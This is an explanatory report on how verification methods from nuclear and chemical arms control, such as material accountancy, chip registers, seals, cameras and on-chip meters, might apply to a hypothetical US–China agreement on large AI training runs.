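# What AI verification can borrow from arms control, and where the precedents fail

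## What is verification, and what would an AI agreement need checked?

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. States have checked one another for about seventy years, first over nuclear materials and weapons and later over chemical weapons, using inspectors, seals, cameras, satellites and paperwork. Many researchers now see those systems as models for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under such an agreement, a government might disclose what its companies are building, or limit some of that work, on condition that rival governments do the same.

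No such AI treaty exists, though the idea entered politics during 2026. In July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Governments have so far gone no further than talk. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue in which they will share testing methods and create an alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

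### Judging compliance

Monitoring is narrower than verification. It means gathering the data on which the judgment rests, such as a photograph of a large new building with rows of cooling equipment on its roof. Verification involves deciding whether the building is a data center, whether its owner should have reported it, and whether the omission is serious enough to raise with the other government.

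That decision is always made without certainty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as "sufficient confidence", meaning an acceptable probability of detecting a significant violation. Each government decides for itself what counts as "acceptable" and "significant", and the negotiators then have to find terms both can accept. Those judgments also depend on the stakes. Hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads changes little between two nuclear powers, but hiding a tenth of 100 could matter a great deal, so deeper cuts require closer checks.

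Governments put up with all this because some agreements that both sides want are impossible without it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each fears being the only one to hold back, so both race. Reliable information about the other side reduces that fear.

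Most verification systems begin with a declaration, which is a party's own report of what it has, where it is and what it is used for. The party under inspection (a state, or a company on its territory) is the host, and the state or organization that checks it is the inspector. The inspector has to check that the declaration is correct by visiting what the host reported and comparing it with the report. Checking that the declaration is also complete is much harder, because the inspector has to look for facilities and activities that the host did not report. In Iraq, for example, international inspectors concentrated on declared material in declared facilities until 1991, while the country ran a secret nuclear weapons program.

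### Checks inside states and checks between rivals

The nuclear policy analysts Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who draw on nuclear history for AI often mix two kinds of checking. The first is done by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants to make sure that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification because it checks what happens inside a country. The inspector is a third party, and a country that accepts IAEA inspectors does not get to send its own inspectors anywhere in return.

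Arms control treaties call for inter-state verification, in which the parties check one another. The parties negotiate the rules for each treaty, so the rules vary widely. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 detects explosions from a distance.

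A US–China agreement on AI would not fit neatly on either side of this division. Most of what needs checking belongs to private companies and has ordinary commercial uses, as civilian reactors do. But the parties are military rivals, and each would probably want its own people to see the evidence, as Washington and Moscow did. The inspector would then also be a competitor with good reason to study the host's technology. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and that companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead.

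Both kinds of checking can combine cooperation with methods that need no permission, such as satellite imagery and intelligence gathering. For AI, Harack and colleagues expect these unilateral methods to reveal the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power supply. They expect the methods to reveal very little about the computations themselves, so checking those requires the host's participation.

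The value of comparing AI to nuclear weapons is disputed. Panda and McKeon are wary of such comparisons, but they think nuclear history is helpful on verification. Their main warning is that domestic and international politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

### Why most proposals check chips

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers in a training run, which usually takes weeks or months. A computer program processes a huge amount of text or other data, compares the model's output with what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training runs on AI chips, specialized processors that do many simple calculations at once, and developers connect thousands of them in data centers. "Compute"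 means both this computing capacity and the number of arithmetic operations that a task uses.

When training is over, the model's weights fit in a file. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, uses similar chips and buildings to training. An inspector who finds a data center therefore does not yet know whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers with an old one, or doing something unrelated to AI.

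In principle, an agreement could track any of the ingredients of AI development. Data and code are poor candidates because anyone can copy them and large amounts fit on portable equipment. Electricity use leaves large traces, but almost everything else in an economy uses electricity too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI chips avoid both problems because they have fewer unrelated uses than electricity and, in the numbers that matter, take up far more room than stored data.

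AI chips are also hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The paper also compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they overlap heavily. Most rely on registers of chip locations and on inspectors at data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is typical. It would limit the number of operations used in training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

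However, the amount of compute behind a model is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, and a system built to monitor thousands of chips will miss work done on a few dozen. Baker and colleagues accept this limit partly because catching small-scale work would mean inspecting small businesses and consumer hardware. They concede that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

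### An example agreement

To judge what the older methods could do for AI, suppose that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and every site with more than 10,000 high-end AI chips, and to open both to checks. These thresholds are round numbers chosen for convenience, not estimates of where danger begins. The agreement bans no runs or sites, so a party breaks it only by leaving one out, describing one falsely, or refusing the checks.

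The two thresholds fit together. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so assume that the developer gets 40 percent of the theoretical speed. Then:

- 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
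- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The run takes 29 days with 100,000 such chips, 290 days with 10,000, and nearly eight years with 1,000. A run large enough to require declaration would therefore take more than nine months at a single site too small to require it.

Newer, faster chips reduce this margin. If each chip does four times as much work, 10,000 of them complete the run in about 72 days. A lasting agreement would have to count computing power in a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, or revise its chip count regularly. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect that no fixed quantity of compute can stay out of reach forever, because chips improve, factories make more of them, and programmers learn to do more with each operation.

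A large run also doesn't have to happen in one place. Eleven sites with 9,000 chips each would all escape the site rule, yet together they could finish the run in about 29 days if the developer could link them without losing much speed. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will become practical, so that their proposals don't depend on it being hard. Baker and colleagues define scattered chips under one owner's control as a single cluster. In the example agreement, only the rule on training runs would cover such a case, and an inspector would have no declared building to visit.

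A site at the threshold holds only about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, based on the estimate of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It would draw roughly 10 megawatts if its chips were H100s.

### What the inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verification of large-scale AI into subgoals, adapting a framework that the IAEA uses. Three of these subgoals apply to the example agreement.

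- **Declared uses are as claimed.** If a company reports that it spent the spring training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the inspector needs evidence that this run took place, with the size and the result that the company described.
- **Known sites are fully accounted for.** A company can describe one run truthfully and keep quiet about what its chips did for the rest of the year. At a site with 100,000 chips, one unexplained month is enough to hide a run above the threshold.
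- **No hidden sites exist.** The inspector needs grounds for believing that the host has no large data center, and no large scattered collection of chips, outside its declaration.

Another subgoal in their framework is to check that declared models have the properties the rules require, such as a passing result on a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The example agreement has no such rule, so it doesn't need this check. That makes it simpler than many real proposals, but by less than it may seem. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, since an inspector must identify which models, data and code a host actually used before testing them.

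As a rule of thumb, verification is only as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations and 80 percent of unreported work at known sites, but only 30 percent of hidden sites. A host that has decided to cheat will build a hidden site, so the overall chance of detection is about 30 percent, however good the other checks are. But a secret data center is expensive, and a host might accept a higher risk of discovery to avoid building one. A host could also split a forbidden run evenly between unreported time at a known site and a hidden site, staying under the threshold at each. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the level the whole agreement is meant to catch.

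Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise think that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but that devices to monitor the chips need substantial research before anyone should rely on them against a determined state.

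The arms control precedents are much more developed, and Mayhew and colleagues trace the history of most of them. The precedents differ widely in what they check and who checks it. The years below are when states concluded each agreement.

| Agreement | What it checks | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | That nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons stays in peaceful use | IAEA inspectors |
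| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Long-range missile launchers and missile defenses | The United States and the Soviet Union, each with its own satellites and other intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A ban on biological weapons, with no routine checks | No inspectorate |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Elimination of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors, plus satellites |
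| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | American and Russian inspectors, plus data exchanges and satellites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destruction of chemical weapons and peaceful use of chemical plants | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | Nuclear explosions anywhere | Member states, using data from an international sensor network |
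| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Limits on Iran's nuclear program | IAEA inspectors |

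## Can AI chips be accounted for as nuclear material is?

IAEA safeguards, the system for checking that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, rely on material accountancy. The operator of a nuclear plant records how much uranium or plutonium it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare those records with their own counts and measurements. The chip registers in most AI proposals would apply the same method to computing hardware. Although chips are far easier to count than plutonium, a correct count of them proves much less.

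### How the IAEA balances the books

Accountancy starts with dividing a plant into material balance areas. An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a fuel factory, as long as the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves it. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, supports it with weighing records, shipping papers and laboratory results, and reports changes to the national authorities, who pass the reports on to the IAEA.

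About once a year, the operator stops work, clears out the equipment as far as possible, and counts and measures everything in the area. The resulting physical inventory listing gives each material's type, quantity, exact location and form, such as pellets, powder or gas (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the listing with the ledger and test randomly chosen items from it. A portable radiation detector can confirm that a can holds plutonium. To measure the amount precisely, inspectors weigh the can and send a sample of its contents to a laboratory.

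The last step is to close the material balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and ends with 590 kg. The books show 10 kg unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or it may never have existed, because every figure comes from an imperfect measurement. Measurement error also sometimes makes the result negative, so that the plant seems to have gained plutonium. CNIC's *Data*, a tally of Japan's plutonium by an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, adds that a gap too small to matter in any one year can add up to more than a bomb's worth over several years.

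The IAEA does this work on a modest budget. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted 3,136 visits in 2023, which took 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days each. The number of visits has not risen since then, although the IAEA said the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still growing in 2024.

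The IAEA's regular safeguards budget, which pays for inspections, was about 139 million euros a year in the late 2010s. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes budgets as strained and says that new equipment and methods depend heavily on voluntary contributions. Massimo Aparo, who runs the safeguards department, considers its finances tighter than ever, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

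### How much, and how soon

The objective of the standard safeguards agreement, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA has defined both "significant" and "timely" numerically.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make one bomb. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, which allows for some waste in manufacture, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The deadlines for detection are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. If inspectors discover a theft within that time, other governments can still act before a bomb exists. The table combines the IAEA's estimates of that time with the goals listed in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere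 Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | About a week (metal) to three weeks (oxide) | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About a week (metal) to three weeks (oxide) | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
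| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three months to a year | One year |

Spent fuel gets a longer deadline because a state would first have to dissolve it and extract the plutonium behind heavy shielding, and low-enriched uranium gets one because it needs further enrichment. The last two columns match only loosely, and plutonium already in metal form could be made into bomb parts weeks before the deadline. The goals are still in use, and in July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

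An annual inventory can't meet a one-month deadline, so inspectors return between inventories and rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material since they last measured it.

The IAEA also adjusts its effort to the country. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that staff list the possible routes to a bomb in each state and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as "near term" and one of five years or more as "long term". The agency checks shorter routes, and those that use more sensitive material, more often and more intensively. Lyman notes that the IAEA may also relax its deadlines in states where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear work.

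### Why the plutonium never quite adds up

Accountancy works well for sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, but badly at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder. It works worst at reprocessing plants, where operators dissolve spent fuel in acid to recover the plutonium. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed the extent of the problem in a 1990 paper, which Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited fifteen years later.

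Miller's example was Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium. The international standard at the time assumed a measurement error of 1 percent. Then:

- The standard error of the yearly balance is 1 percent of 7,500 kg, or 75 kg.
- To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any gap smaller than 1.645 × 75 kg ≈ 123 kg.
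- A real loss of exactly 123 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it.
- To set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, the loss has to be larger by another 123 kg, which makes about 247 kg.

Miller's own figure was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Stealing one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing.

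Taking inventory more often helps. With monthly inventories the same formula gives about 21 kg, but the operator would have to halt the plant twelve times a year, and 21 kg is still enough for two bombs. The IAEA once accepted a relaxed standard based on what its measurements could detect, but dropped it in 1991. Lyman acknowledges that some people saw this as a tightening of the rules, but suspects that it mainly hid an embarrassing number.

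Lyman also collects cases in which the measured amount of nuclear material did not match the records. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the gap had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material, but the operator could measure this residue only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the boxes, and in November 1996 announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

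A pipe at the Thorp plant in Britain leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and the escaped liquid contained around 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's nuclear material accountants raised the alarm before the safety staff did. But four years earlier, the operator had told an IAEA symposium that it was tracking its material in nearly real time.

Lyman doesn't report a theft in any of these cases, and the evidence ends in 2005. The IAEA also doesn't rely on the material balance alone at such plants. But the cases show that a discrepancy in the accounts can go unresolved for years while the operator and the inspectors argue over what it means.

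### Counting chips

Chips can be counted, whereas nuclear material has to be measured, and two plants that measure the same shipment of plutonium rarely get the same figure. If a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 15,000 and ends with 104,000, then 1,000 chips are missing and measurement error can't be the reason. Each chip can carry a serial number, so an inspector can also identify which 1,000 are missing. In a registry, the manufacturer would record each sale and the buyer each arrival, and the two entries would have to match exactly.

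Inspectors don't need to examine every chip either. Suppose that a list has N chips on it, that d of them are dummies or don't exist, and that the inspector accepts a probability b of missing them all. If the inspector checks n chips at random, each false one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the number of checks:

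n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips listed at a site are dummies, an inspector needs to check about 299 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. That is a few days' work for a small team. If only 100 are dummies, the inspector needs about 2,950 checks, and if only ten are, about 25,900.

An AI agreement would therefore need its own significant quantity, meaning the number of missing chips worth detecting. In the example agreement, a natural choice is 10,000, about the number at which a site must be declared. If a country declared 10 million chips and 10,000 of the entries were false, about 3,000 checks across the whole country would probably expose at least one. By this measure, AI chips compare very well with plutonium. However, the 10,000 threshold would need revising as chips get faster, unlike the IAEA's 8 kg for plutonium.

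The formula assumes that inspectors sample chips at random and test them reliably, and a host could interfere with both. If inspectors visit sites one at a time, the host can truck the same chips ahead of them, so the inspectors would have to freeze chip movements or visit many sites at once. Serial numbers printed on casings are easy to copy, so a convincing check would test the chip itself, for instance by having it complete a calculation at the expected speed or respond with a secret code that the manufacturer built into it. Some of these tests would interrupt customers' work.

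Chips also wear out, and companies replace them every few years with better ones. A registry has to follow each chip until somebody resells or destroys it. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips reports 5 percent of them as broken each year. If the reports are false, the company can set aside 10,000 working chips in two years, enough to run a second site large enough for the agreement to cover. Inspectors would want to see the broken chips or watch them being shredded. Nuclear accounting has the same problem. In 2003, Japan attributed 106 kg of a 206 kg plutonium shortfall at its Tokai reprocessing plant to liquid waste, and Lyman questions how anyone could have known the amount so precisely.

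Sampling, of course, tests only the entries on the list. Finding smuggled chips, or chips that a host never listed, takes other methods.

### Who would keep the register?

Krawec's paper has the most detailed comparison of the IAEA's methods with what AI verification would need. It goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program and looks for an equivalent of each for model development and for compute. It rates these equivalents on technical difficulty, whether they need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt them, and how soon they could start.

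Krawec discusses three of the tools at length and rates how feasible each would be. The AI version of the physical inventory listing, rated low, would be a confidential report of everything in a data center, from the chips and memory to the network equipment and cooling. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating, partly because many of them already publish documents on the abilities and risks of new models. A public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping records, modeled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day, gets the highest rating. Independent researchers could build it without government permission.

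These ratings are one researcher's judgments. Krawec calls hardware inventories conceptually sound, and the low rating mainly reflects the lack of an international body with the power to demand them. Two governments that signed the example agreement would already have dealt with much of that problem, either by creating such a body or by agreeing to report to each other.

They would then face a different problem, because the inventory might go straight to a rival, and a full list of network and cooling equipment would help that rival copy the design. A list of chips and their locations would be enough for the site rule in the example agreement.

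### What the chips were doing

Even a perfect register of AI chips couldn't show how the chips had been used. Nuclear accountancy doesn't have this limit, because if all the plutonium is still in storage, nobody has made it into a bomb. A chip owner could spend a month on a secret training run without moving any chips, and would still pass a full inventory the next day.

In this respect chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself. Lyman points out that a commercial enrichment plant doesn't normally hold any material fit for a bomb. The worry is that the operator will rearrange declared centrifuges to produce some, and counting the centrifuges can't rule that out.

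An inspector could try to account for the work the chips do as well as the chips themselves. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year, and a run at the threshold uses about 2.9 million of them. The inspector would add up the declared uses and check whether that many chip-days were left unaccounted for.

But this has the same problem as accounting for plutonium, because nobody can tell exactly how much a chip has been used. If the yearly total had a standard error of 1 percent of the site's capacity (an invented figure), the smallest gap the inspector could reliably detect by Miller's formula would be 1.2 million chip-days. That is less than half a run, which would be good enough. With an error of 5 percent, it would be 6 million chip-days, or two runs. As with reprocessing plants, the largest sites would be the hardest to account for. At a site with a million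 chips, even a 1 percent error could hide four runs.

### A deadline before training ends

The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on the work that remains after nuclear material is diverted. A state that has diverted plutonium still has to shape it into a weapon, and until it does, inspectors might find and recover the plutonium.

Inspectors have no such interval with a finished AI model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host can copy it as soon as training ends, and because the original stays in place, an accountant would find nothing missing. If the inspectors discover the training run, the host can delete the file in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere.

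Under the example agreement, then, the time available to detect a violation is at most the length of the training run. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 29 days, or about a week if the chips are four times as fast. The real deadline is somewhat earlier, because other governments need time to respond and a model that is nine-tenths trained may already be useful. Developers would have a copy of such a model, since they save the weights throughout training in case the hardware fails. By comparison, the fuel factory at Tokai took more than two years to resolve its discrepancy after the public learned of it.

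A yearly count could not meet such a deadline, and a monthly count would often be too late at the largest sites. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips are doing while they are running. They could station people at every large site or, more plausibly, leave instruments running inside buildings that the host controls.

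## Can monitoring equipment be trusted inside the building of the party it watches?

IAEA inspectors leave seals and cameras behind between visits to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has opened, moved or swapped an item since an inspector last verified it. If the record is intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Instruments in a data center would have to record what thousands of chips are doing, which is much harder than recording whether a container has stayed shut.

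### Seals, tags and cameras

A seal is designed so that nobody can open it and close it again without leaving a trace, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The traditional IAEA seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a loop of wire with a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over the ends. Inspectors record the unique markings on the inside of the cap before using it. On a later visit they replace the seal and take the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record. The agency may therefore learn of tampering only after its inspectors have left the site.

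Some newer seals use optical fiber instead of wire. In one type, light passing through a bundle of fibers makes a pattern of bright and dark spots, which the inspector photographs at installation and again on the next visit. Electronic seals send pulses of light around the loop and log the time of every opening. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed its latest electronic seal at eight facilities in four countries. It also had "laser curtains" at five facilities. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container separately.

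Tags let inspectors confirm that an object is the same one they saw before. American weapons laboratories developed a missile tag made of tiny reflective particles in clear plastic. The particles settle at random, so each tag glints differently when an inspector lights it from several angles, and copying the arrangement is extremely difficult.

Cameras and radiation sensors can monitor activity that seals can't, such as a crane moving spent fuel across a pool. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities, about one in eight of the sites under safeguards. The American Nuclear Society had earlier reported 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. Remote transmission saves inspectors from traveling to collect data and reveals faults sooner. It has also helped the IAEA track nuclear material at sites in Ukraine that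 the war made hard to reach.

The equipment rarely breaks down. The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems above 99.9 percent, meaning that fewer than one use in a thousand failed. That figure covers breakdowns but not deliberate attacks.

Seals have a poor record against deliberate attacks. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 kinds of seal, many of them commercial, and found that people with ordinary tools could defeat most of them within minutes. Expensive and high-tech models did not reliably do better. Johnston argued that inspectors could catch many of the attacks with training in what to look for.

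After using a metal seal for more than forty years, the IAEA publicly invited ideas for a better one. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency wanted clearer signs of tampering, better unique markings, and a seal that inspectors could verify on the spot. The new seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate with a unique etched pattern, and inspectors check it with a handheld reader. The agency is gradually replacing the metal seal with it.

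### Whoever held it last

All this equipment spends months in a building that the host controls. An inspector who brings a camera to a plant needs to know that the pictures come from that camera, show what happened, and reach headquarters unaltered. Specialists call this authentication. The host needs to know that the camera contains no hidden microphone or radio, records nothing outside the agreed area, and won't start a fire. This is called certification, and Mayhew and colleagues expect hosts to demand a formal certification process for any sensor that operates near a warhead.

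The two checks interfere with each other. The host's engineers have to open the camera to certify it, and the inspector then can't be sure that they returned it unchanged. If the inspector takes it away to check it again, the host has the same worry. No order of checks satisfies both sides, because whoever held the camera last could have altered it.

One remedy is for engineers from both sides to design the device together, keep it simple enough for each side to understand fully, and build many identical units, so that neither side knows in advance which one will be used. For example, the host might supply 20 units, and the inspector would pick one at random to install and ten others to take home and dismantle.

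- If the host has altered one unit, the chance that the inspector installs it is 1 in 20, or 5 percent.
- If the host has altered two, the chance of installing one of them is 10 percent, but the chance of also missing the other is only 9 in 19. Together that makes about 4.7 percent.
- With just two units, one to install and one to dismantle, a host that alters one of them succeeds half the time.

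The inspector examines spares because the host may never release the unit in use, since its memory might hold traces of something secret it measured. Random choice also can't expose a flaw that every unit shares. If all 20 contain a processor from a factory the host controls, the dismantled units will match one another and still be unsafe.

After installation, the inspector relies on the enclosure and on cryptography. IAEA cameras sit in housings that show signs of any attempt to open them, and the IAEA protects their data with three layers of cryptography. With a digital signature, a common technique, the device uses a secret key to compute a code from each picture, and nobody without the key can produce a matching code for an altered picture. But a signature can't show that a sensor was measuring the right thing, so a power meter on the wrong cable would still produce valid signatures.

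These remedies make cheating riskier but don't rule it out. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work on ways to verify plutonium from weapons programs. Mayhew and colleagues list equipment authentication among the questions the initiative never resolved.

### Reducing a measurement to yes or no

Warheads make the conflict worse, because a radiation measurement detailed enough to prove that an object is a warhead may also reveal how it is built. An information barrier is hardware or software that takes in the full measurement and releases only the answer to an agreed question, usually yes or no.

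The two sides can define a "yes" by agreeing on attributes, such as a range for the energy of the gamma rays the object emits. A range that is too narrow gives away part of the design, while one that is too wide might let other radioactive material pass. They can instead compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This keeps the details hidden, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe the template is real, such as having picked it at random from weapons in the declared stockpile.

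The UK–Norway Initiative, which ran from 2007 to 2015, tested an information barrier in a 2009 exercise in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. A detector measured the gamma rays from a closed container, and jointly developed electronics checked for the signature of cobalt. The inspectors saw only whether the object had passed. The exercise showed that the procedure was workable, but cobalt holds no design secrets, so neither team had much reason to cheat.

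Similar systems for real warheads are fairly mature, according to Mayhew and colleagues, but no treaty has used one. Researchers are also developing zero-knowledge protocols, which are designed to prove a statement such as "this is a warhead" while revealing nothing else. A drawback is that negotiators and officials have to trust a complex method that few of them understand.

### Instruments for AI chips

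The example agreement would similarly need equipment that can determine whether a site has carried out an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations. The raw data would be at least as sensitive as radiation measurements from a warhead. It could include the weights of a company's best model, the code that trained it, and customers' private data.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines those ratings with the research needs that Baker and colleagues set out in 2025.

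| Equipment | What it would record | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters for a whole site | Total electricity use | In use, but too coarse to identify AI training |
| Software that classifies workloads | Patterns in power, network and chip activity | Works with cooperative hosts, with no systematic tests against disguised work |
| Security features on chips | Which software a chip is running | Some are common, but none is ready for use against a determined state |
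| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Number of operations performed | Proposed, with no working prototype |
| Recorders on the cables between chips | Data that chips exchange | Proposed, with open problems in both the device and the analysis |

Chips already have some of the necessary parts. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and can produce a signed statement of what software is running. Nvidia's H100 also counts its operations and memory accesses. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a meter, because engineers designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

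A stronger proposal puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check every instruction and all the data going in and out. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari cites a forecast that on-chip meters in general would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a reasonably complete system would be five and a half to eight years away even if work began now.

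Chips also make the earlier remedies harder to apply. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and an inspector who dismantles a spare has to establish that none of them serves a hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip against its design as an open research problem. The problem is immediate for a US–China agreement, because each government would have to trust chips from the other's companies.

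Devices outside the chip avoid part of this difficulty. Both sides could design them for security from the start, and some versions could attach to existing chips. Recorders on the network cables are promising because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. But Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They add that nobody yet knows how to prove from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only what its owner claimed.

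Power meters are the simplest option. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, nearly 700 times as much, so an inspector would almost certainly notice it. But climate simulations and financial modeling also use a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published figures on how often inspectors relying on a power meter would mistake them for AI training.

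Combining power data with network and chip activity helps. In cooperative settings, classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. If they also mistook 5 percent of other jobs for training, a site running 1,000 such jobs a month would still produce about 50 false alarms. Under the example agreement, training a model isn't suspicious in itself, so the inspector needs to know how large the run was and whether several smaller jobs were parts of one large one.

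### A changing computation

A seal works because the inspector knows exactly what it should look like on the next visit. A data center has no such fixed state, because its owner installs new software, trains new kinds of models, and moves customers' work from chip to chip, all for legitimate reasons. Change alone is therefore not a sign of cheating, so somebody has to interpret the changes an instrument records.

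The best way around this may be to use the host's declaration as the template. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the host declares what its chips did, and secured computers rerun small parts of that work to check the declared results. Meters then show whether the declaration accounts for all the computing done at the site. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified, where such checks could run without exposing the host's models to the inspector.

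Sampling keeps the work manageable. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run at the threshold uses about 8 percent of a year's chip-days. If the host disguised the run as other work and spread it over the year, a random sample of 37 pieces of the record would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the hidden run.

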